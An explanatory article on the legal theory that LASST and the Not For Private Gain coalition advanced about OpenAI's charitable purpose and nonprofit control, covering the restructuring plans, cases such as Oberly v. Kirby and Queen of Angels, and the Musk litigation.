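# LASST's legal theory of nonprofit control and charitable purpose at OpenAI

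## LASST, OpenAI's structure and the plans to change it

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a US nonprofit that uses lawsuits, court briefs and public advocacy to make new science and technology safer. Much of its work since late 2024 has concerned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, set up a commercial company under the charity in 2019, and in December 2024 proposed to let a commercial company run the business on its own. LASST and its allies argued that the law barred this because the charity has a legal duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. LASST and its allies also argued that the charity's board may not hand control of the technology to investors, and that the attorneys general of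 Delaware and California can stop a board that tries.

The argument partly succeeded. In October 2025 the two attorneys general let OpenAI restructure, subject to 20 conditions, and the charity kept some of its powers over the business and lost others.

### LASST and its allies

Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years' experience, founded LASST in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*, an entry in a guide for AI whistleblowers. He was previously a partner at a major trial firm, according to the host of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Whitmer. In its profile, LASST describes its main concern as catastrophic risk from advanced AI and biotechnology. It brought together virologists, epidemiologists and public health professionals to file amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders to a case offer the court) in litigation over the origins of COVID-19.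 The aim was to deter dangerous research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. LASST also runs a fund that pays the legal costs of people who blow the whistle on unsafe AI systems.

Two of Whitmer's colleagues, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich, have signed documents on OpenAI with him. Rashkovich, LASST's senior counsel, came from the Federal Trade Commission's Technology Enforcement Division, where he was a staff attorney, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Ben Rashkovich*.

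LASST entered the OpenAI dispute by helping the advocacy group Encode write an amicus brief in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company and its chief executive. It then helped organize Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that took the argument from that case directly to the two attorneys general in an open letter.

The letters are joint work. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, is the first signatory on the first three documents, and Encode's Nathan Calvin signed all of them. More than thirty people signed the first letter, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, the Harvard law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig, and ten former OpenAI employees, Hedley among them. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who wrote a book on public benefit corporations, signed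 that letter and then joined the much smaller group behind the second, which is the most technical of the series on corporate law. Nobody has published an account of who drafted what. LASST helped build the theory and has kept pressing it, but the theory belongs just as much to Hedley and Encode.

### The legal forms

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn money, but it cannot pay out its surplus to private people. Its certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state, sets the aim to which its assets are dedicated. For a charity, that aim is called its charitable purpose.

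A limited liability company (LLC) does have owners, who can arrange its affairs largely by private contract, in an operating agreement. The agreement can give one party all management of the company and can rank another goal above profit, and OpenAI used it to do both.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders and a stated public benefit. OpenAI (2024) describes it as a structure that obliges a company to balance the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public benefit. Under the default rules, a PBC's directors need not put the public benefit first. A company can also stop being a PBC. When OpenAI (2025) defended its choice of a PBC, it pointed to xAI, Musk's AI company, as a competitor with the same structure. LASST found from xAI's corporate filings that xAI was no longer a PBC, despite what it had told the public and at least one court.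 LASST concluded that the form is not a robust way to ensure safe AI. xAI's case shows that a company can drop the form without much notice, though OpenAI would find this harder because one of its 20 conditions requires it to warn the attorneys general before it changes its mission.

Directors of all these bodies owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in someone else's interests. Directors of an ordinary company owe them to the corporation and its shareholders, while a charity's directors owe them to its purpose and beneficiaries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors."

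Humanity cannot hire a lawyer to protect its interest in the nonprofit, so that role falls to state attorneys general, who are their states' chief law enforcement officers and also oversee charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, has authority because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California's, Rob Bonta, has authority because the nonprofit keeps its charitable assets there. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that attorneys general have far more power over a charity than over a business, so their special authority over OpenAI's business extends only as far as the charity's control of it. If the charity gives up control of the company, the attorneys general lose most of their power over it too.

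### From research charity to capped-profit company

The table sets out who has controlled OpenAI's work, or would have under plans that it later changed.

| Structure | Who directs the AI business | What the nonprofit has | What investors have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's board | Everything | No stake |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board, through a manager it wholly owns | Management control and all profit above the caps | Profit shares, up to a cap |
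| Plan of December 2024 | The PBC's board | Ordinary shares, without control | Ordinary shares |
| Revised plan of May 2025 | The PBC's board, under nonprofit "control" of an unspecified kind | A large block of shares | Ordinary shares, no cap |
| Outcome of October 2025 | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints | 26% of the shares, power over board seats, and approval rights on safety and security | Ordinary shares, no cap |

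OpenAI began as a research lab with no products or revenue. Its founders worried that Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind, would build AGI first and answer to shareholders when it did. They wanted a lab free of that pressure. By OpenAI's count, donors gave it $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. The coalition puts the donations at $130.5 million.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that AGI would take more computing power than any donor would fund, and they estimated the cost at around $10 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which later became an LLC. Its early investors included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Altman later called the arrangement a "strange intermediate" between a nonprofit, where he thought too little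 would happen, and a for-profit, where too much would.

Not For Private Gain (2025), the coalition's second letter, traced the chain of control. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the for-profit LLC. This gave the nonprofit management control, the power to direct the for-profit LLC's operations. Under the operating agreement, the for-profit LLC's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Investors' profits were capped, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

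The nonprofit controlled the LLC as its manager and did not need a large ownership stake to do so. Press reports in 2023 put its equity at about 2%. A later offer of more shares, however generous, was therefore an offer of something other than the control it already had.

### The restructuring and the letters

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the LLC into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. In return for its interest in the LLC, the nonprofit would receive PBC shares at a value set by independent advisers. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the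 interests of those who would finance the mission."

Whitmer and the coalition read the plan as making the nonprofit a minority shareholder, though OpenAI did not use that term. Reports the next month supported their reading, putting the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company depending on the valuation.

The coalition wrote to Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings on April 17, 2025, and published the letter on April 23. It argued that moving control over AGI from the nonprofit to a for-profit company would betray the charitable purpose and breach the directors' duty to it, whatever the price, and that the attorneys general should stop the plan. The signatories listed six governance safeguards and warned that losing nonprofit control would eliminate most or all of them.

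OpenAI changed its plan on May 5. It would still convert the LLC into a PBC and remove the profit caps, but the nonprofit would "control" the new company and hold a large block of its shares. OpenAI did not explain what control meant. Even a shareholder with a majority of the votes normally has only shareholder control, which means it can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions, but does not manage the company.

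The follow-up letter of May 12 addressed that gap. Not For Private Gain argued that shareholder control of an ordinary PBC would not preserve a legally enforceable duty to put the mission first, so OpenAI should write that duty into the PBC's certificate and back it with real enforcement powers. The tone was friendlier than in April. The signatories said the revision might be "a step in the right direction" and asked for details.

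Months of negotiation with the attorneys general followed. On September 11, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion.

The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI Group PBC replaced the LLC. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the holdings at closing as 26% for the nonprofit, worth about $130 billion, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its 26% stake is worth over four times the figure in the January reports, but its percentage of the company grew much less because OpenAI's valuation had risen in the meantime. The nonprofit no longer has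 the right to profits above the caps.

The nonprofit now controls the PBC through its power to appoint and remove every PBC director. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also require safety measures and halt a model's release. At closing, however, the nonprofit's directors were mostly appointing themselves, because the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC and sits only on the nonprofit's board.

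Delaware issued a statement of no objection to the plan. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it and had won concessions on charitable assets and safety.

In November, the coalition concluded in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was still contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the plan of December 2024. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI in one respect. The coalition wrote that OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit under the original plan, but OpenAI's December announcement did name "the OpenAI mission" as the PBC's public benefit interest, although this was only a non-binding statement of intent.

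It is hard to establish how much the coalition contributed to the change. LASST claims that its work helped convince OpenAI to back off the first plan, and the timing is consistent with that, since OpenAI reversed course 12 days after the letter became public. But the attorneys general were already at work. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would mean it started about a year before the letter. Whitmer recalls that Jennings filed her own brief in *Musk v. Altman* around the time of the December plan. OpenAI credited the two offices and unnamed "civic leaders."

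Whitmer does not claim to know either. He told 80,000 Hours that the coalition saw itself as an "adjunct" to the attorneys general's staff, who could subpoena documents but had less background in AI. His best evidence of influence is small. One of the final agreements used the word "primacy", which is not a standard legal term but had appeared in the coalition's advocacy. The letters probably helped, but nothing public proves that they were decisive.

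LASST and Encode released a fourth document in September 2026, without Hedley or the professors. Not For Private Gain (2026) warned that the nonprofit may not be exercising the oversight of the PBC that the conditions were meant to secure. Two months later Whitmer was one of the lawyers for four nonprofits in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a California suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The suit rests on business law and does not depend on the attorneys general. Its defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose control over the business LASST had defended in 2025.

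## Establishing what the charitable purpose requires

Every later step of the coalition's argument depends on the purpose stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI amended in April 2020. The certificate defines that purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and excludes "the private gain of any person."

Not For Private Gain took these words literally to mean that the nonprofit must ensure a benefit to humanity. Building AGI is one way of trying to do that, so the nonprofit must put the benefit first whenever building AGI threatens it. The dispute is over this priority. The coalition did not treat building AGI as a distraction, and it accepted that nobody is better placed to make AGI safe than the organization that builds it.

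If OpenAI's charitable purpose were to build AGI, almost anything that helped it raise capital and stay ahead of its rivals would serve that purpose. If the purpose is to benefit humanity, the board has to ask whether humanity would be better off with OpenAI ahead of its rivals, and that depends on what sort of organization OpenAI is. The coalition argued that OpenAI's legal duty to humanity was the main thing separating it from its competitors, and that the restructuring would remove that duty.

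OpenAI has worded its mission both with and without a commitment to build AGI. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a May 15 letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, refers in one place to "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" and in another to a "mission to build AGI that benefits all of humanity." Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs an affiliate, the mission is that safe AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity." If development is part of the mission, a decision to stop building AGI can look like a failure to carry it out. But an affiliate's agreement cannot amend the nonprofit's certificate, and the Aestas agreement, like the LLC's, puts the mission ahead of profit.

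### Plain meaning and outside evidence

Courts in Delaware and California read a certificate of incorporation much as they read a contract. A Delaware court enforces the plain meaning and considers outside evidence only if the wording is ambiguous, while a California court considers outside evidence whenever it helps to prove a meaning the words could reasonably have.

*Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991) shows how strict the Delaware rule can be. Family members were fighting over a charitable foundation, and one side relied on a letter in which their father expressed the hope that later generations would take an interest in managing it. The Delaware Supreme Court gave the letter no legal weight. The foundation's certificate did not guarantee any family member a place, and the father could have had it amended to do so if he had wanted.

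It is unsettled whether California or Delaware law would govern OpenAI's purpose. In its May letter, OpenAI declined to argue the question while it was cooperating with both states' attorneys general. The coalition thought it would win under either state's law because the text is plain and the history is consistent with it.

Much of that history is in the OpenAI Charter, which sets out the principles the company follows in pursuing its mission. Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. That would make little sense if OpenAI's purpose were to build AGI itself. The stop-and-assist commitment would make even less sense, since it would require OpenAI to stop competing to build AGI in some circumstances.

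The founders made similar statements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. OpenAI's founding announcement described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's mission statements from year to year and found that this phrase remained in 2020 and 2021, after investors had come in. He also found that in 2018 OpenAI deleted a line about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. A court that admitted mission statements as evidence would have to decide which year's version counted.

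Some of the record favors OpenAI. The Charter says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and OpenAI's lawyers quoted this to Bonta in support of raising more capital. Altman's 2015 email proposing a nonprofit lab also proposed "startup-like compensation" for its staff, so private reward was part of the idea from the start. The evidence that profit ranks below the mission is strong, but the evidence that the nonprofit must manage the business itself is much weaker, so the coalition relied on the law on directors' duties for that point.

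### The directors' duty in Oberly v. Kirby

*Oberly v. Kirby* is the coalition's main authority on the duty of OpenAI's directors. Delaware's attorney general lost that case on every claim.

F. M. Kirby set up the foundation in 1931 for religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes. It was a nonprofit corporation whose members elected its directors. By 1973 his grandson Fred was the only member left, although the certificate required at least three. Fred appointed no new members for eleven years, then secretly made his wife and four children members. When his siblings, who were directors, tried to force the new members out in 1986, Fred's family voted the siblings off the board.

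The siblings sued, and Attorney General Charles Oberly joined them. Oberly also challenged a 1985 share swap. Shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, made up 80% of the foundation's assets, and the foundation would have owed a special federal tax unless it sold most of them. It exchanged about 1.1 million of them for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned, at market prices. The four directors who approved the swap for the foundation, Fred and his siblings, all held large blocks of Alleghany stock.

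Oberly asked the court to judge the swap by trust law, which almost forbids trustees to make deals in which they have a personal interest. The court refused, holding that a founder who creates a charitable corporation instead of a trust has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law, and that Kirby's choice deserved respect. Under those rules, a deal in which directors have an interest can stand if independent directors approve it or a court finds it entirely fair. The court found the swap fair because any other way of selling the shares would probably have brought in less. It also left Fred in charge. He had violated the certificate by leaving the places empty, but he had since filled them, and nobody had proved that he harmed the foundation.

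The court limited this flexibility in a way that helps the coalition. Walsh wrote that because a charity has a limited purpose, the people in charge of it have a "special duty" to pursue that purpose and protect the charity's assets. An action that puts the assets at risk or is "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals violates the certificate and is therefore ultra vires, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. In a footnote, the court added that approval by disinterested directors would not save a transaction that clearly threatened the purpose. An attorney general could still challenge the transaction after such approval, but would bear the burden of proof.

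Of these passages, the one on the special duty is solid law, because the court said that it had to apply this standard to Fred's conduct, applied it, and repeated it in its conclusion. The footnote is much less secure, because the foundation had no disinterested directors and the court left open how closely it would review approval by such directors. That open question matters for OpenAI, which describes its board as majority independent. Nothing the Kirbys did failed the test, so the opinion contains no example of a charity that failed it.

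Just before the special-duty passage, the court also wrote that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of charity directors' "facially valid decisions." OpenAI's explanation of its restructuring fits that rule well. Its board judged that without more capital, OpenAI would be overtaken by richer companies with no charitable mission. To overcome that explanation, the coalition would have to show that giving up control endangered the charitable purpose, because a court would not stop the plan merely for being unwise.

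OpenAI's facts are better for the coalition than those of *Oberly* in one way. The Kirby foundation could meet its broad purposes by giving to almost any good cause, and the court observed that swapping one portfolio for another did not substantially affect its work. OpenAI's purpose concerns one technology, and under the December 2024 plan the nonprofit would have given up its power over that technology.

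The *Oberly* court also wrote that an attorney general who does not challenge a deal in which a charity's directors have an interest effectively ratifies it on behalf of the beneficiaries.

Applying corporate law instead of trust law weakens the coalition's position less than it might seem. Corporate law gives directors more room to make deals in which they have a stake, but it does not let them replace the charity's purpose. The court also doubted that the difference was large for such deals, since trustees would have to prove that a deal was in the beneficiaries' best interests and directors have to prove that it was entirely fair.

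### The charitable trust in California

California's courts go further than Delaware's by applying the idea of a charitable trust to corporations. When a corporation organized solely for charitable purposes accepts assets, it holds them in trust for those purposes, even if the donors attached no conditions. The California Supreme Court relied on this rule in *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), in which a nonprofit had allegedly transferred its assets to its own members for nothing. The rule easily covers OpenAI, but the facts of *Lynch* do not resemble OpenAI's. OpenAI's nonprofit received a stake in the business when it transferred assets in 2019, and it would have received shares under the plan of December 2024.

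The coalition's letter instead cited two cases about boards that wanted to use a charity's assets for a different good purpose. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), most of the trustees of a college of osteopathic medicine decided to turn it into a conventional medical school, and a minority of the trustees sued. The California Supreme Court let the suit proceed, holding that a charity must use contributions for the purposes for which it received them, even though other charitable purposes might also benefit the public.

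*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) is closer to OpenAI's situation. A charity founded by Catholic sisters leased its Los Angeles hospital to a private operator and planned to spend the rent on free clinics for the poor. The Court of Appeal held that the charity's purpose required it to keep running a hospital. "The issue is not the desirability of the new use", the court wrote, but whether that use was consistent with the purpose.

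OpenAI's December 2024 plan was similar, since the nonprofit would have handed over the AI business and spent its wealth on health care, education and science. Such work is worthwhile, but under *Queen of Angels* that is no defense if the work serves a purpose other than the nonprofit's own. The plan became less similar in May 2025, when OpenAI promised to keep the nonprofit in control.

These cases remained different from OpenAI's because a judge can easily tell whether a charity still runs a hospital or teaches osteopathic medicine. OpenAI's purpose is an outcome, which a board can pursue in many ways, including some that look like ordinary business. The coalition could say that the nonprofit was abandoning its purpose, while OpenAI could say that it was changing its methods, and a court could not use either earlier case to choose between them.

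OpenAI gave its view of the trust argument in its May 15 letter. It was answering a petition from a different coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, not responding directly to Not For Private Gain. It discussed *Lynch* but not *Holt* or *Queen of Angels*. OpenAI had already dropped the plan that the petitioners attacked on April 9, and it spent much of the letter pointing this out.

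OpenAI's lawyers did not concede that the nonprofit held its assets in trust, but they argued that even if it did, nobody had broken the trust. They said that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its financial stakes in the capped-profit company, and that it had never diverted them to private use. They also said that the nonprofit transferred assets to that company in 2019 at fair value, according to an independent valuation, and that employees received a share of the profits because OpenAI could not otherwise hire the people it needed for the mission. The lawyers compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that pursues its mission partly through a for-profit company it controls.

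This argument answers *Lynch* well but does little to answer *Queen of Angels*, in which the court objected to a change of use and did not need to find that anyone had taken the money for themselves. It also assumes that only financial stakes are assets. If the nonprofit's power to direct the company is also an asset held for its purpose, as the coalition believed, then a fair price for the shares does not resolve the objection. The comparison with Mozilla does not resolve it either, because the coalition wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business.

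### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit brought the charitable-trust claim to trial, but it ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken a trust.

Musk argued as a donor. Fortune (2025) put his contribution at around $45 million and explained that the case depended on whether he had made a binding agreement with Altman and Brockman when he gave it. The coalition's theory requires no such agreement because it is based on the purpose stated in the certificate.

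In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring before trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", so Musk had not shown he was likely to win. She also pointed to evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. But she took the possible harm to the public seriously enough to offer an early trial on that claim. None of her other pretrial rulings came closer to the merits, and this one was only a forecast based on incomplete evidence.

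OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge refused in January 2026, in an order that FindLaw published, so Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment could go forward. OpenAI had argued that Musk lacked standing, the right to bring a claim, because he had donated through intermediary funds. The judge rejected this argument and wrote that accepting it would weaken the enforcement of charitable trusts, according to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman*. She also found that Brockman's private notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" about his commitment to the nonprofit form. These rulings meant that Musk had enough evidence for a jury to hear, not that he was right.

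At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk gave his money without conditions and therefore had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). This argument is central to Musk's theory but has little bearing on the coalition's, because under the rule in *Lynch*, a gift without conditions to a charitable corporation is still a gift for the charity's purposes. Delaware's court agreed in *Oberly* that a donor to such a corporation gives the money outright, but for the corporation to use "for its corporate purposes."

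The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, because it found that Musk had sued after the three-year legal deadline. The nine jurors reached that unanimous verdict on May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. OpenAI argued that Musk's time had run out because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The judge had twice declined to decide this dispute herself and left it to the jury, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

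The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted, but the judge accepted it. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely," as quoted in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). A win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit.

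Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult. The verdict still stood in late November 2026, when the Chinese news site ifeng reported on preparations for a separate antitrust trial between Musk's companies and OpenAI.

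## Judging whether control may pass to investors

In December 2024 OpenAI promised that independent advisers would set a fair value for the nonprofit's stake in the new company. In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain wrote that the "core question" was instead whether selling control would advance OpenAI's purpose or undermine it. Under *Oberly*, the directors' special duty covers the purpose as well as the assets. A fair value would show that nobody had cheated the nonprofit, but not that the nonprofit could still ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

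The test compares a nonprofit that controls OpenAI with one that holds whatever it received for giving up control. The coalition first considered what the nonprofit would lose.

### The six safeguards

Altman told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he named the features that did so. The coalition turned these into five safeguards, added a sixth from OpenAI's Charter, and rated each one under both of OpenAI's plans.

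| Safeguard in the existing structure | Plan of December 2024 | Revised plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Lost | Lost by default |
| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Lost | Lost by default |
| Profit caps limit investors' returns, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Reportedly lost | Lost |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Unknown | Unknown |
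| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Lost by default | Lost by default |
| The stop-and-assist commitment applies | Unknown | Unknown |

The fifth safeguard depended partly on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft no right to AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have subsidized access to AGI or even given AGI to a government. The coalition expected that under the December plan, AGI would belong to the PBC and its investors. It also pointed out that even if the PBC adopted the stop-and-assist commitment, the PBC could later drop it for reasons unrelated to the mission.

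These ratings are more cautious than the coalition's warning that the plan would eliminate "most, if not all" of the safeguards. They mark only the first two as definite losses, and these are nearly the same, since a rule that the purpose comes first has little effect if nobody has a duty to follow it. But these two also matter most, because a board that may put profit first can give up an independence rule or a promise in the Charter whenever keeping it becomes expensive.

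### Whether any price could be enough

The coalition argued that no sale price could leave the nonprofit in a comparable position. Money can buy influence over AGI in principle, but the coalition thought nobody could still buy as much as the nonprofit already had. Under OpenAI's proposal, the nonprofit would have turned to health care, education and science rather than try to buy such influence. The coalition compared this to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

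The comparison works well against the December plan. It would work less well against a plan to spend the proceeds on making AI safe, because the directors could argue that a very rich safety charity would advance the purpose more than an owner that rarely intervened. The coalition would have to rely on its practical claim that money cannot replace control, for which it offered little legal support.

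The support came from a footnote about Hershey Foods, the chocolate company. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which funds a school that Milton Hershey founded for orphans, held 77% of the company's votes. In 2002 the trust's managers set out to sell the whole stake to diversify its investments, and Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. The trial judge, Warren Morgan, barred the managers from committing to a sale while he considered whether they needed the court's approval. The Commonwealth Court, a Pennsylvania appeals court, upheld that order in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002).

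Some of Morgan's reasoning applies to OpenAI. He observed that the managers had not explained why they could not raise any money they needed while keeping control. He also asked whether the higher price a buyer pays for control was "a reasonable trade-off for permanently retaining it."

But Morgan left that question for a fuller investigation. In a footnote, the coalition says that the court found even a premium for control inadequate, but a temporary order cannot establish that. Colins asked only whether Morgan had any reasonable grounds for the order, and declined to decide whether an attorney general may block an otherwise lawful sale. The case also arose under Pennsylvania trust law, which does not bind courts in Delaware or California. The harm that persuaded Morgan was the likely loss of jobs in the town that Hershey had built around his factory.

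Losing control is more serious for OpenAI's nonprofit than for the Hershey trust, because the nonprofit used control of the business to pursue its purpose directly, while the trust needed the chocolate company mainly for income. But OpenAI had a stronger financial argument for giving up control, because it said it was short of money, while the Hershey school had more income than it could spend.

### OpenAI's reasons for restructuring

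OpenAI justified the December plan by pointing to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI. By May 2025, it was saying that making its services available to everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. In an April 2025 filing in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI also said that all its significant competitors could offer conventional equity, which appealed to employees as well as investors. According to the filing, investors in recent funding rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from some commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

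Those terms put real financial pressure on OpenAI, but OpenAI had agreed to them. The coalition asked the attorneys general to find out whether the nonprofit's board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and what the board knew at the time. If it did approve such a round, the board helped create the emergency it later cited as a reason for giving up control.

The coalition accepted that competitive strength might help the mission indirectly, but it doubted that humanity would be better off if OpenAI won. It cited reports that OpenAI had cut back safety testing, had failed to give its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised, and had pressed departing employees into agreements not to criticize it. This evidence is also awkward for the coalition, because the nonprofit was in control at the time. The coalition replied that the remedy for breaking an enforceable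 commitment is to enforce it. This is legally correct, but it is reassuring only if someone is willing to enforce the commitment.

OpenAI had also argued to the White House's science office that American AI had to prevail over China's. The coalition answered that OpenAI was not the only American company at the frontier. If the mission required an American victory, OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government.

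The coalition's best answer was that OpenAI had conflated its capital structure with nonprofit control. Investors were complaining about the capital structure, particularly the unfamiliar profit caps, and OpenAI never explained why simplifying it required ending nonprofit control. The May revision supported the coalition's argument, since OpenAI now said the nonprofit could stay in control while the company moved to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock."

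OpenAI also promised that the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The coalition replied that the nonprofit would only be exchanging its existing economic interest for shares. OpenAI had put no value on the control that the nonprofit would lose. The coalition added that the nonprofit was already free to make grants. It had granted about $10.3 million in 2020 and $2.6 million in 2023. These sums are small for the parent of such a valuable company, which gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that the old structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the business. Shares that it could sell would help, but the nonprofit did not need to give up control to get them.

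### Public Citizen's alternative

The coalition wanted the attorneys general to preserve the nonprofit's control, but Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the nonprofit no longer had any real control. In a letter of December 17, 2024, *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, it argued that the business had been running the nonprofit since November 2023. That month, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, pressure from the business and its investors brought him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

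Public Citizen therefore wanted any payment for the business to go to a new charity with no ties to OpenAI. It thought the existing board could not bargain at arm's length because Altman sat on it and would also run the company on the other side of the deal. An outside valuer would not solve the problem, since the two conflicted parties would employ the valuer. Public Citizen also objected to paying the nonprofit in shares, because a $30 billion stake, about a fifth of the company, would probably make the same compromised board the largest shareholder.

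Public Citizen went further after OpenAI announced a stake of more than $100 billion in September 2025. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its shares and controlling interest to new charities that would pursue the original mission. If they would not do that, it asked them at least to transfer the shares to independent charities.

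The September proposal could pass the coalition's test, because a charity with the same purpose would still control the business. The December proposal would have protected the money from a conflicted board, but it could not pass the test, because no charity would have controlled the company, even if the recipient of the money were well run.

Public Citizen's doubts about the board were reasonable, and the coalition partly shared them. The April letter asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to ensure the board had its own staff, budget, expertise and information. The two groups differed mainly over whether the board could be reformed. The attorneys general did not dissolve the nonprofit, which received the shares itself.

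### Why electing directors falls short of management control

After May 5, the dispute was about what "control" would mean. In its follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain assumed in OpenAI's favor that the nonprofit would have enough votes to choose the PBC's board, but argued that this would still be less control than the nonprofit had over the LLC.

The argument begins with the duties of the PBC's directors. Delaware's statute (8 Del. C. § 365) requires a PBC's board to manage the company in a way that "balances" shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). If OpenAI copied the nonprofit's purpose into the PBC's certificate word for word, the board would have to balance that purpose against the other two interests, whereas the LLC's operating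 agreement put it first. Brockman recognized this difference in 2019. When asked why OpenAI had not become a PBC, he replied that it needed to "custom-write rules" on duty to the Charter, capped returns and full nonprofit control.

The nonprofit would also have less power to act. The coalition relied on *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff* (2005), in which the Delaware Supreme Court observed that holding most of the votes is not enough to put a shareholder "in a position of active control." In *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* (Wiblin, 2025), Whitmer gave the example of an unsafe model about to be released. The nonprofit could stop the release as the LLC's manager, but as a shareholder it could only choose directors and hope that they would stop it.

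If the nonprofit dismissed the directors for letting the release go ahead, their replacements would owe the same balancing duty and face the same facts. They might therefore feel bound to make the same choice, even if they expected to be dismissed too.

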